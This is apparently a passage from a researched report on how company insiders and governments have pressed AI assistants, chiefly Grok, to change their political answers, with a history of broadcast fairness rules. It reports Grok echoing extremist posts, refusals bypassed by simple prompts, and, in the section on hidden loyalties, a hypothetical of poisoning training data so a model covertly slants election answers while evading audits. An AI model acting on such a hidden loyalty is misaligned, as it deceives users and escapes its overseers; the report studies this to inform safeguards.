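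| 7–8 July | Old instructions made Grok echo extremist posts | A code update | X users and xAI | 16 hours | Suspended replies and removed the old code |
| 9–15 July | Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts | The model's own reasoning | X users | Up to six days | Added a line to the prompt |

### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured how xAI's prompt changes affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, with the 16 May prompt, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 and declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, Grok said that the left was associated with more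 violent incidents.

By 11 July the changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times that the statistics blog FlowingData quotes. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers swung left just after the Hitler posts and back to the right within days. xAI had temporarily withdrawn the "politically incorrect" instruction. Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders with the 8 July prompt and two with the 11 July prompt.

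The reporters also tested Unprompted Grok, a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the strongest evidence in the Grok record that the public version's slant came from written instructions. The test does not show what the person who wrote them intended, and 41 survey questions cannot measure how Grok treats a particular candidate. The reporters also could not test any instructions that xAI had not published.

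Musk's own posts show that he took part in the editing. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his favourite subjects, according to the Florida public radio station WUSF (2025). On 12 July he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). He blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and said that the next one should be much better. The answers that moved left support his complaint that a prompt gives limited control. An owner dissatisfied with prompts therefore has a reason to change the training data, which is much harder for outsiders to inspect.

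### Grok and Grokipedia in 2026

xAI now advertises Grok's politics. In March 2026 a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk shared screenshots in which Grok answered "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land and whether Trump is racist. ChatGPT and Claude answered yes to the first question and declined to give a one-word answer to the second.

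In October, the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose a candidate in almost 500 midterm races. They used the API and insisted on one name. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The consumer apps refused the same request, though Parikh says simple prompts got around the refusals and produced similar recommendations.

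The two models' preferences seem to have come from different sources. When the researchers repeated 30 of the races without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, which suggests that its preference came from training. Grok refused to choose 27 times and picked Democrats the other three times. With search on, it cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent. Control over Grok's choices therefore probably came mainly through search. Grok also switched to the Democrat more readily when the Republican had a major scandal.

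Begeek also reports that a request to Grok's API included about 1,240 extra tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, which the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may contain hidden political instructions or only directions for using the search tool. Musk has an obvious motive, having given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates, according to Begeek, but the study does not show that he or anyone else at xAI ordered the result. OpenAI, whose model leaned even further the other way, says the test does not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT.

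xAI also publishes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of an Ohio governor who signed an abortion ban. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, and Grokipedia adds that the governor is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier that judges whether a text supports conservatives put the probability near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's. A single sentence proves little, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament and found that Grokipedia cited more low-quality sources than Wikipedia did. Its article on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, included an accusation about the Jimmy Savile sexual abuse case that Musk himself had made.

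Grokipedia can affect people who never use Grok. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant could show up in answers from other companies' assistants. Users can suggest corrections, but Grokipedia stopped reviewing them in April without announcing it (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). Grokipedia depends on one operator to keep its review process running, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors can correct one another.

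### What platforms did before chatbots

Social networks and search engines had changed what people saw about politics years before Grok existed. The companies usually gave a legal, technical or commercial reason for the changes.

| Case | What the company did | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, October 2020 | Blocked links to a New York Post story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop | Its ban on sharing hacked material | Changed the rule within two days |
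| Meta in Australia, February 2021 | Blocked news on Facebook | A bill that would make it pay publishers | Restored news after about a week, when the government agreed to amend the bill |
| Meta in Canada, from August 2023 | Blocked news on Facebook and Instagram | A law that would make it pay publishers | The block was still in place during the April 2025 election |
| Google in Brazil, May 2023 | Put a link on its search page to a text criticising a bill to regulate platforms | Explaining its concerns about the bill | Removed the link after the justice ministry threatened fines |
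| Twitter, February 2023 | Reportedly multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000 | Technical faults that had hidden his posts | Engineers reportedly lowered the multiplier |

Twitter's case most resembles Besley and Prat's buried scandal, since the story was about Hunter Biden, whose father was a candidate in a presidential election three weeks away. The executives who blocked the story were not Twitter's owners, and the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the decision a mistake. Anyone could still read the story on the newspaper's site, and other outlets covered the block, so the story was not buried. If an AI assistant had left the story out of its answers, users would have seen no error message.

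Meta and Google were defending their businesses against legislation and had no need to favour a party. The day before a planned vote in Brazil, Google put a link on the country's main search page saying the bill could increase confusion there about what is true or false. The legislature then postponed the vote. Other opponents had lobbied hard against the bill, so the link may have made no difference. In Australia, Facebook's block also removed the pages of health departments and emergency services, which the company called inadvertent. A dominant AI company facing a law it dislikes would have the same motive, and could argue its case in answers about the law instead of in a link that everyone can see.

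The newsletter Platformer reported that engineers worked overnight to change the algorithm to boost Musk's posts, after he became angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. Unlike the other cases in the table, this case became known because people inside the company talked to reporters. Vanity may explain the change better than politics, but it gave Musk a larger audience when he later campaigned for Trump. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, Australian academics, found that views of Musk's posts jumped around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. Somebody also tried to assassinate Trump that day, so public interest may account for part of the jump.

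### Whether an owner is entitled to choose the line

Newspaper owners have always chosen their papers' politics, and Musk can argue that he is doing the same. Mainstream assistants mostly lean left in outside tests, so a conservative one adds variety to the market. Metaxa and Engler's point that every company chooses its model's politics also supports his argument. American law protects much editorial choice as free speech.

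This argument is convincing when an owner declares the slant and users can easily go elsewhere. xAI's "non-woke" marketing is a declaration of sorts, but the company also promises "political neutrality", and someone who believes that promise has no reason to discount the answers as they would a partisan newspaper's. The argument covers an owner's preference for low taxes, which is an editorial position, but not hiding reports of the owner's own misinformation, which serves his private interest and would fail Ball and Hackemann's test for misuse. Nor does it cover an employee who secretly edits a prompt, because the right to choose the editorial line belongs to the owner.

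The defence is weakest for a country that relies on one assistant. Musk's claim to balance the market depends on there being other assistants to balance. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the Grok cases show how easily insiders can change answers, but not how much such changes would affect a nation. If an assistant that half a country relied on announced a slant, most voters would know, but many would still have nowhere else to ask.

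### Which internal checks would have worked

Under two-person approval, no change goes live until a second employee agrees to it. This would probably have stopped the February edit, which an employee made without asking anyone, unless the second employee also wanted to please Musk. In May somebody got around xAI's existing review process, so the software that deploys changes has to enforce the rule. Approving the wording would not have helped much on 7 July, because a code update brought back old harmful lines. To catch them, xAI would have had to test the assistant's replies before release. Two-person approval could not have stopped Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, because there was no instruction to reject.

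Requiring a second person's approval does little when the owner is steering, because that person works for him, and Musk was editing the prompt himself. Approval would restrain an owner only if he could not dismiss the approver, as with a trustee who has a legal duty to users. xAI has announced no such arrangement.

A change log records who changed what and when. xAI probably had one in May, because it could give the time of the edit to within minutes. But the company did not publish the name of the person responsible, so the public had to trust its account. A log helps investigators find a rogue employee. If the owner ordered the change, the log helps only when someone outside the company can read it and the owner cannot delete entries.

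Published prompts were the most useful check in the Grok cases. The Times could not easily have run its test without them, and users could link Grok's new tone in July to the two instructions that xAI had just added. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their prompts. Anthropic also logs its changes, but the log covers its apps and not the API, and its published prompts omitted the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

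The weakness of publishing prompts is that the company decides what to publish. Willison blamed the gap in July on xAI's manual updates and recommended software that publishes every prompt automatically when it goes live. By November 2025 xAI's repository also included text that it inserts before API requests, which may be the kind of text that made up the 1,240 extra tokens a year later. Outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the live system. Even when prompts are published, an owner can write a slanted one and defend it, as Musk has done. Publication may even push an owner to slant retrieval or training instead, which he does not have to publish.

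Published behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, let users tell when an assistant doesn't behave as its maker said it would. OpenAI told Miller that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. Any such figure depends on the company's own definition of bias, and the Convovo study shows how differently a model can behave when someone demands a single name. Rules can restrain employees if managers enforce them, and xAI said in May that the edit had violated its policies. But an owner can rewrite the rules or interpret them to suit himself. Musk has described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" throughout, and he appears to regard each move to the right as a move towards the truth.

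All of these checks also need employees who are willing to object. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leadership. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler, says that he had worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias after the Hitler posts, but it does not accuse Musk of steering Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not immediately comment. If they are true, a manager below the owner could remove the person responsible for checking for bias.

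### Loyalties hidden in the model

An insider with access to training could change what a model says about politics without editing its prompt. They could give it a secret loyalty, training it to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while otherwise behaving normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes building such models and reports that a narrow loyalty can escape auditors who can only question the model.

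Suppose an employee adds to the post-training data a few thousand examples of the assistant playing down corruption stories, but only about one party and only in the month before an election. The published prompt would still be accurate, and the prompt log would show no edit. A second engineer who approved the training run might see only a file name. Monthly audits would find nothing until the campaign was nearly over, and by then the assistant could have answered millions of questions. To catch this, a company would have to record where every training example came from and have someone independent of the training team inspect the examples, but an owner could order the team to skip both steps.

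Nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a commercial assistant. The known Grok cases were cruder, involving one-sentence instructions that users could read or replies so strange that reporters noticed within hours. Because crude interference is the most likely to be discovered, the public record probably understates how often insiders try something subtler, at xAI or at companies that publish less.

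## Governments that pressed a platform to change its answers

Company insiders can change an assistant's answers themselves, but a government usually has to make the company do it. Governments have tried content laws, purchasing rules, punishment, blocking and private threats. The evidence is best when they act openly, because laws, contracts and court files are public. Private threats come to light only when somebody sues or talks to a reporter.

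### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in making rules on political content a condition of offering a chatbot. In August 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, brought in provisional measures that require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority, or that harms the nation's image. These terms are too vague for a developer to know whether a model may describe a particular protest, so in practice the limits depend on tests.

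According to Ball and Hackemann, the regulator reportedly makes each provider prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that its model gives "safe" answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused, or 2,500 to 5,000, concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. All these figures come from one 2024 source.

A national standards committee has published lower minimums in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites this document as the rule that bars Chinese models from violating the core values. It sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions and 500 questions that the model should refuse. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the second group. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent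 of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by making its model silent on politics, because the model has to give acceptable answers about the political system.

The state also supplies some of the text that models learn from. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" developed by the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, and note that the authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets, in 2023. In May 2024 the regulator revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

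This system lets the government control answers without modifying any model. The company chooses the filters and the training. The regulator then tests the results with questions, much as outside auditors do, but a Chinese company that fails is not allowed to launch. Developers elsewhere face lighter rules, but Ball and Hackemann warn that any law against harmful AI content could come to cover political speech, perhaps in the name of national security. American officials already say this has happened with the EU's Digital Services Act.

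### What the US government will buy

The Trump administration has used federal purchasing to press AI developers. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and objective and to admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

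The Office of Management and Budget issued the instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Most of the memorandum concerns disclosure, and its definition of neutrality leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that "woke" appears only where the memorandum cites the order's title, and that the rest reads like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

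| When | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Every purchase of a language model | The acceptable use policy; summaries of the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way to report answers that break the principles |
| When the agency decides that it needs more | System prompts; the types of output that filters restrict; training done outside the United States; changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules; results and methods of political bias tests; changes made by a reseller |
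| To avoid where practicable | Model weights and other sensitive technical data |

A company that changed its model to satisfy the Chinese government or the European Union might therefore have to tell the US government. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which followed on 8 May, requires a new clause in contracts where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, though not yet in the contracts under which companies run the department's laboratories. Suppliers must test for political bias, correct it at their own expense, and give advance notice of changes to training data or filters that could affect neutrality. The department can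 ask to see system prompts and can withhold payment.

The Energy Department's clause is also stricter than the order. The order forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, while the clause requires that a model's default answers not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Most mainstream assistants lean left in outside tests, probably without anyone ordering it. Their makers could comply with the order by disclosing their prompts and specifications, but officials could still treat the lean itself as a breach of the clause.

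A clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, would reach further, but it was still a draft in August. GSA published a revised version on 17 June. The clause could take effect through formal rulemaking or as a deviation from the existing purchasing rules, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). Suppliers would have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, as another law firm, Crowell & Moring, notes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

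### Protecting taxpayers or influencing everyone's assistant

Supporters of the order can argue that the government is only choosing its own tools, and that a caseworker who asks a model to summarise a housing rule should not get a partisan version. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the December memorandum relatively limited, because it bans no particular model and asks mainly for information. Citizens might benefit if suppliers had to write down how they test for political bias.

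Critics see these measures as a way to influence what everyone reads. Mitra and colleagues argue that the order seeks to "strong-arm" companies into the administration's ideology. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and three other organisations objected to GSA's draft. They warned that it does not define terms such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy", while the government could judge compliance by its own benchmarks and end the contract of any supplier that failed. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, added that officials would not have to tell suppliers how they test. A supplier would therefore have good reason to guess what the administration wants and slant its answers that way.

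The order's effect on ordinary users depends on how a company complies. A special system prompt for government customers would not change the public version, but a company that relied on post-training might retrain one model for everybody. Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies, but smaller developers may not be able to afford that.

Except in Grok's case, the Brookings tests found little sign that companies had adjusted their chatbots to please the administration. OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias tests within four months of the order, but they also had commercial reasons to do so. The order's text fits the taxpayer reading better than critics allow, especially because vendors can comply through disclosure. The risk is that officials could use the discretion the clauses give them to punish a supplier that annoys them.

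### The punishment of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a government punishing an AI company for its public statements. The dispute did not concern Claude's political answers, but officials could use the same tools against a company whose assistant criticised them.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act,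 a law for securing essential goods, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that companies working with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated matters. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

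Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how a company can prove that a government retaliated against it for speech. The company must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

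The officials had published their motives. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and the under secretary who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation complained in it of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also acted as if they did not believe their own warning. The day after the designation, the same under secretary told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

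The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. It backed away from its earlier suggestion that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see or change a model after delivery. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Lin found no sign that Anthropic planned this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

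In April, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, refusing to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a conflict. The court also ordered the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

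On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

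On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, with one designation unlawful and the other still in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals ruling could affect companies that have never argued with the Pentagon. Every developer can shape a model before delivering it, so officials could make the same case against any of them and choose which one to pursue. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. The government's concern has some basis, since an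 owner could also use hidden changes in training to slant an assistant's politics. But a purchaser that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, and Lin's ruling left the department free to do that.

The penalty was also much larger than the lost government business. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because other customers would have to leave too. Anthropic fought over limits that it considered essential to its purpose. A company facing the same threat over one paragraph about the president might change the paragraph rather than fight.

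### Blocking, and threats against staff

Turkey blocked some of Grok's posts on X in July 2025, after the chatbot posted insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. An Ankara court ordered the restriction under laws that make insulting the president a crime, and Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said it covered about 50 posts. The authorities could block individual posts because Grok had replied in public. A private answer has no public web address to block, so a government that objected to one would have to block the whole assistant or make the operator change the answer.

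On 17 September 2021, the first day of a three-day parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed the Smart Voting app from their Russian stores after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had built the app to tell people in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The Washington Post later reported that security agents had visited the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to take the app down.

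Two days before Turkey's presidential election in May 2023, Twitter announced that it had restricted some content there to keep the service available. It later said that it had received what it understood as a final threat to slow down the whole site, and that it had acted on four accounts and 409 posts named in court orders. The threat was believable because Turkey had restricted Twitter for several hours that February, after the earthquakes. Musk defended the decision by saying that the alternative was a slowdown of all of Twitter.

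That defence deserves some weight, since Turkish voters would have lost a major source of news on the eve of an election. But it also gives any government a reliable way to press a platform, because the more people depend on a service, the more easily its owner can justify giving in. Voters could at least learn from Twitter's announcement that something was missing, whereas an assistant could leave information out of its answers without their knowing.

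Brazil's electoral court also orders platforms to remove political content, and such orders are not always abuse. An order from an independent judge, with published reasons and a right of appeal, is much easier to contest than a demand from a security agent at an employee's door.

### When officials only ask

Under the First Amendment, US officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade private companies, but may not use government power to coerce a company into suppressing speech for them. The Supreme Court explained this distinction in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider their business with the gun-rights group. The group alleged that she also offered Lloyd's of London leniency on unrelated violations if it cut ties with the group. The court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed.

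A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be to get such a claim heard. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because their thousands of pages of messages between officials and companies did not link particular officials to particular removals or show a real risk of future censorship. The court noted that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before some of the pressure began. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

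Government pressure would be harder to prove with an AI assistant than with deleted posts. A user would have to show that an official's demand changed the answer, although answers also vary by chance and with each update. The author of a deleted post knows what was removed and can complain, but a softened answer about a minister has no such author, and the minister's opponents may not know that anyone received it.

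The company has evidence of the pressure but seldom wants to use it. If it gave in, suing would expose its own part in the censorship and invite further trouble from the government. Anthropic sued because it had refused the government's demands, and it won in California largely because officials had boasted online about punishing it. Pressure applied privately, such as by phone, would have been harder to prove.

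Letters from state attorneys general fall between persuasion and coercion, because these officials can investigate the companies they write to. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism and another declined to rank them. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies shape their chatbots' output.

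States can legitimately act against a company that advertises a neutral assistant and secretly slants it, because that deceives consumers. Bailey's letters, however, started from a ranking of one politician, which is a matter of opinion, so they look more like pressure over a viewpoint than consumer protection. He could not order the companies to change the ranking, and there is no public evidence that any of them did. But complying with a demand for records is expensive, and a company can avoid the next one by making its chatbot refuse such questions.

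Courts can stop this kind of investigation when the target challenges it. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order against Texas's attorney general, who had demanded records from the watchdog group Media Matters after it criticised X.

### One dominant assistant or many

In Besley and Prat's model, silencing one outlet costs a government less than silencing ten. This is less true of threats that work only if the government can do without the company.

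A threat to stop buying is stronger when there are many suppliers. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that his department "had many other vendors to choose from". He could not easily have said that to the only company whose assistant the whole government used, and might instead have relied on his other threat, to compel the company to supply its product on the government's terms. A dominant company could probably resist purchasing rules better than a small one, but if it gave in, the answers nearly everyone gets might change.

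A government can block a minor chatbot with little complaint and leave people to use rivals that obey, but blocking an assistant that half the country uses for school and work would anger many people who have no interest in politics. The company behind such an assistant would also lose more from a block, so a government might get its way just by threatening one, as Turkey did with Twitter.

Of the ways a government can press platforms to change their answers, content law depends least on how many companies there are. China had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and each had to meet the same standards at its own expense. Having many assistants to choose from therefore gives citizens little protection when the law binds all of them, unless they can reach a foreign service.

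Concentration helps governments most when they apply pressure privately, because fewer companies could expose them. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of revealing an improper request through a refusal, a leak or a lawsuit. If the companies decide independently, an official's risk of exposure is 10 percent when approaching one company, 27 percent with three and 65 percent with ten. But if all ten need the same export licences or data-centre permits, they may all keep quiet to protect them, and the risk could be much closer to 10 percent.

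## What broadcasting fairness and ownership rules achieved

Long before AI assistants, lawmakers worried that a few companies could control a country's political news, because early radio and television audiences could receive only a handful of stations. They wrote four kinds of rule. Until 1987 the United States required broadcasters to treat controversial issues fairly, and it still requires them to offer rival candidates equal opportunities. Britain requires broadcasters to treat political controversy with due impartiality, meaning even-handedness that suits the subject and the programme. Many countries also limit how many outlets one owner may hold or how large an audience those outlets may reach. Regulators have enforced most of these rules for decades, so the results give some idea of what would happen if a government applied them to a dominant assistant.

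### The American fairness doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, adopted the fairness doctrine in 1949. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011) explains that a station had to spend a reasonable amount of airtime on controversial issues of public importance and let people with contrasting views speak about them. Without waiting to be asked, the station had to work out which opposing views mattered and who could best present them, and give those speakers free time if nobody would pay. Under later rules, a station that attacked somebody personally had to tell that person within a week and offer a chance to reply, and a station that endorsed a candidate had to offer time to the candidate's rivals.

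The FCC enforced these rules mainly by acting on complaints. It asked whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, without judging whose opinion was right. It could order a station to give time to the missing view and, in the worst cases, take away its licence.

Almost all enforcement concerned balance. Listeners complained when a programme was one-sided but seldom when a station ignored a subject, so a cautious station could avoid trouble by saying little. One radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults that it had already spent money preparing, because it feared the cost of a complaint. Dan Rather, the CBS news presenter, recalled that when he started out at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, the radio journalists worried about the FCC and the newspaper's journalists did not.

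In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged controversial programmes. Two years later it refused to punish a television station in Syracuse, New York, saying the doctrine violated the First Amendment. An appeals court upheld that decision without ruling on the constitutional question.

### Radio before and after 1987

The best evidence that the doctrine discouraged political programming comes from what radio stations did after it ended. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, counted the formats of American stations from 1975 to 1995. On AM radio, news, talk and public affairs rose from 4.3 percent of formats in 1975 to only 6.7 percent in 1987, then reached 27.6 percent by 1995. On FM the increase was much smaller, from 4.6 percent to 7.4 percent over the 20 years. Hazlett and Sosa had earlier compared the doctrine to a tax on controversial speech in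 *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997).

The end of the doctrine probably wasn't the only cause. The number of FM stations doubled in those 20 years, and because FM sounds better, AM stations were losing their music listeners and needed something else to broadcast. Satellite distribution also made national call-in shows cheaper. Hazlett and Sosa accept that talk suited AM better than FM, and argue that the repeal let AM stations take advantage of that. The timing supports their argument, but other things also changed in the late 1980s, and a single break in a trend can't show which change caused it.

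Their figures also measure the amount of talk, not its balance. A station with one conservative host all day counts the same as a station that holds debates. Conservative hosts came to dominate political talk radio, so many listeners may have heard more about politics but from fewer points of view.

A fixed quota for non-entertainment programming seems to have made little difference. Until 1981, the FCC expected AM stations to devote 8 percent of their airtime to it and FM stations 6 percent. Hazlett and Sosa found little change in the supply of news and talk after the FCC dropped these guidelines.

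A fairness duty would probably push an AI assistant towards silence as well. An operator facing fines for one-sided answers could have its assistant refuse political questions, as Gemini did in the Brookings tests. A duty to cover important issues would be more useful against a buried scandal, but the FCC hardly enforced that duty, because doing so would have meant monitoring every station and knowing what mattered in every community. The duty would be easier to enforce against an assistant, since a regulator could ask it about the scandal and check the answer. The regulator would still have to decide which allegations were credible enough to require an answer, and a government could abuse that power.

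### How both parties used the doctrine

Politicians could use the fairness doctrine to make hostile broadcasting expensive. According to Hazlett and Sosa, who draw on a 1975 book by the former CBS News president Fred Friendly, Democrats organised complaints against conservative radio in the early 1960s. They first targeted stations that opposed President Kennedy's nuclear test-ban treaty, then turned to the 1964 election. The party paid people to monitor broadcasts and handed out kits explaining how to demand airtime. By November 1964 the campaign had produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

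This campaign produced the case that took the doctrine to the Supreme Court. In November 1964 a small Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company aired an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book against the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. The station offered to sell Cook time to reply at the price Hargis had paid, $7.50 for 15 minutes. Cook insisted on free time, and the FCC sided with him. The Supreme Court apparently did not know that the Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance and helped him complain. Most stations stopped carrying Hargis.

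The doctrine also worked as intended in those 1,678 hours, since listeners heard replies they would otherwise have missed. But the Democrats who organised the campaign wanted the programmes off the air, and in Hargis's case they largely succeeded.

President Nixon's staff used similar pressure on the television networks. For two and a half years, White House aide Charles Colson telephoned the heads of CBS about once a month to complain about coverage. In mid-1973, after a meeting at the White House, CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches. It resumed about four and a half months later, when a memo about the meeting leaked. Nixon also targeted The Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate scandal. The newspaper needed no licence to print, but its Florida television stations needed licences to broadcast, so Nixon's allies challenged those. All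 the challenges failed, but the Post had to pay to defend itself.

### Equal time and the FCC's moves in 2026

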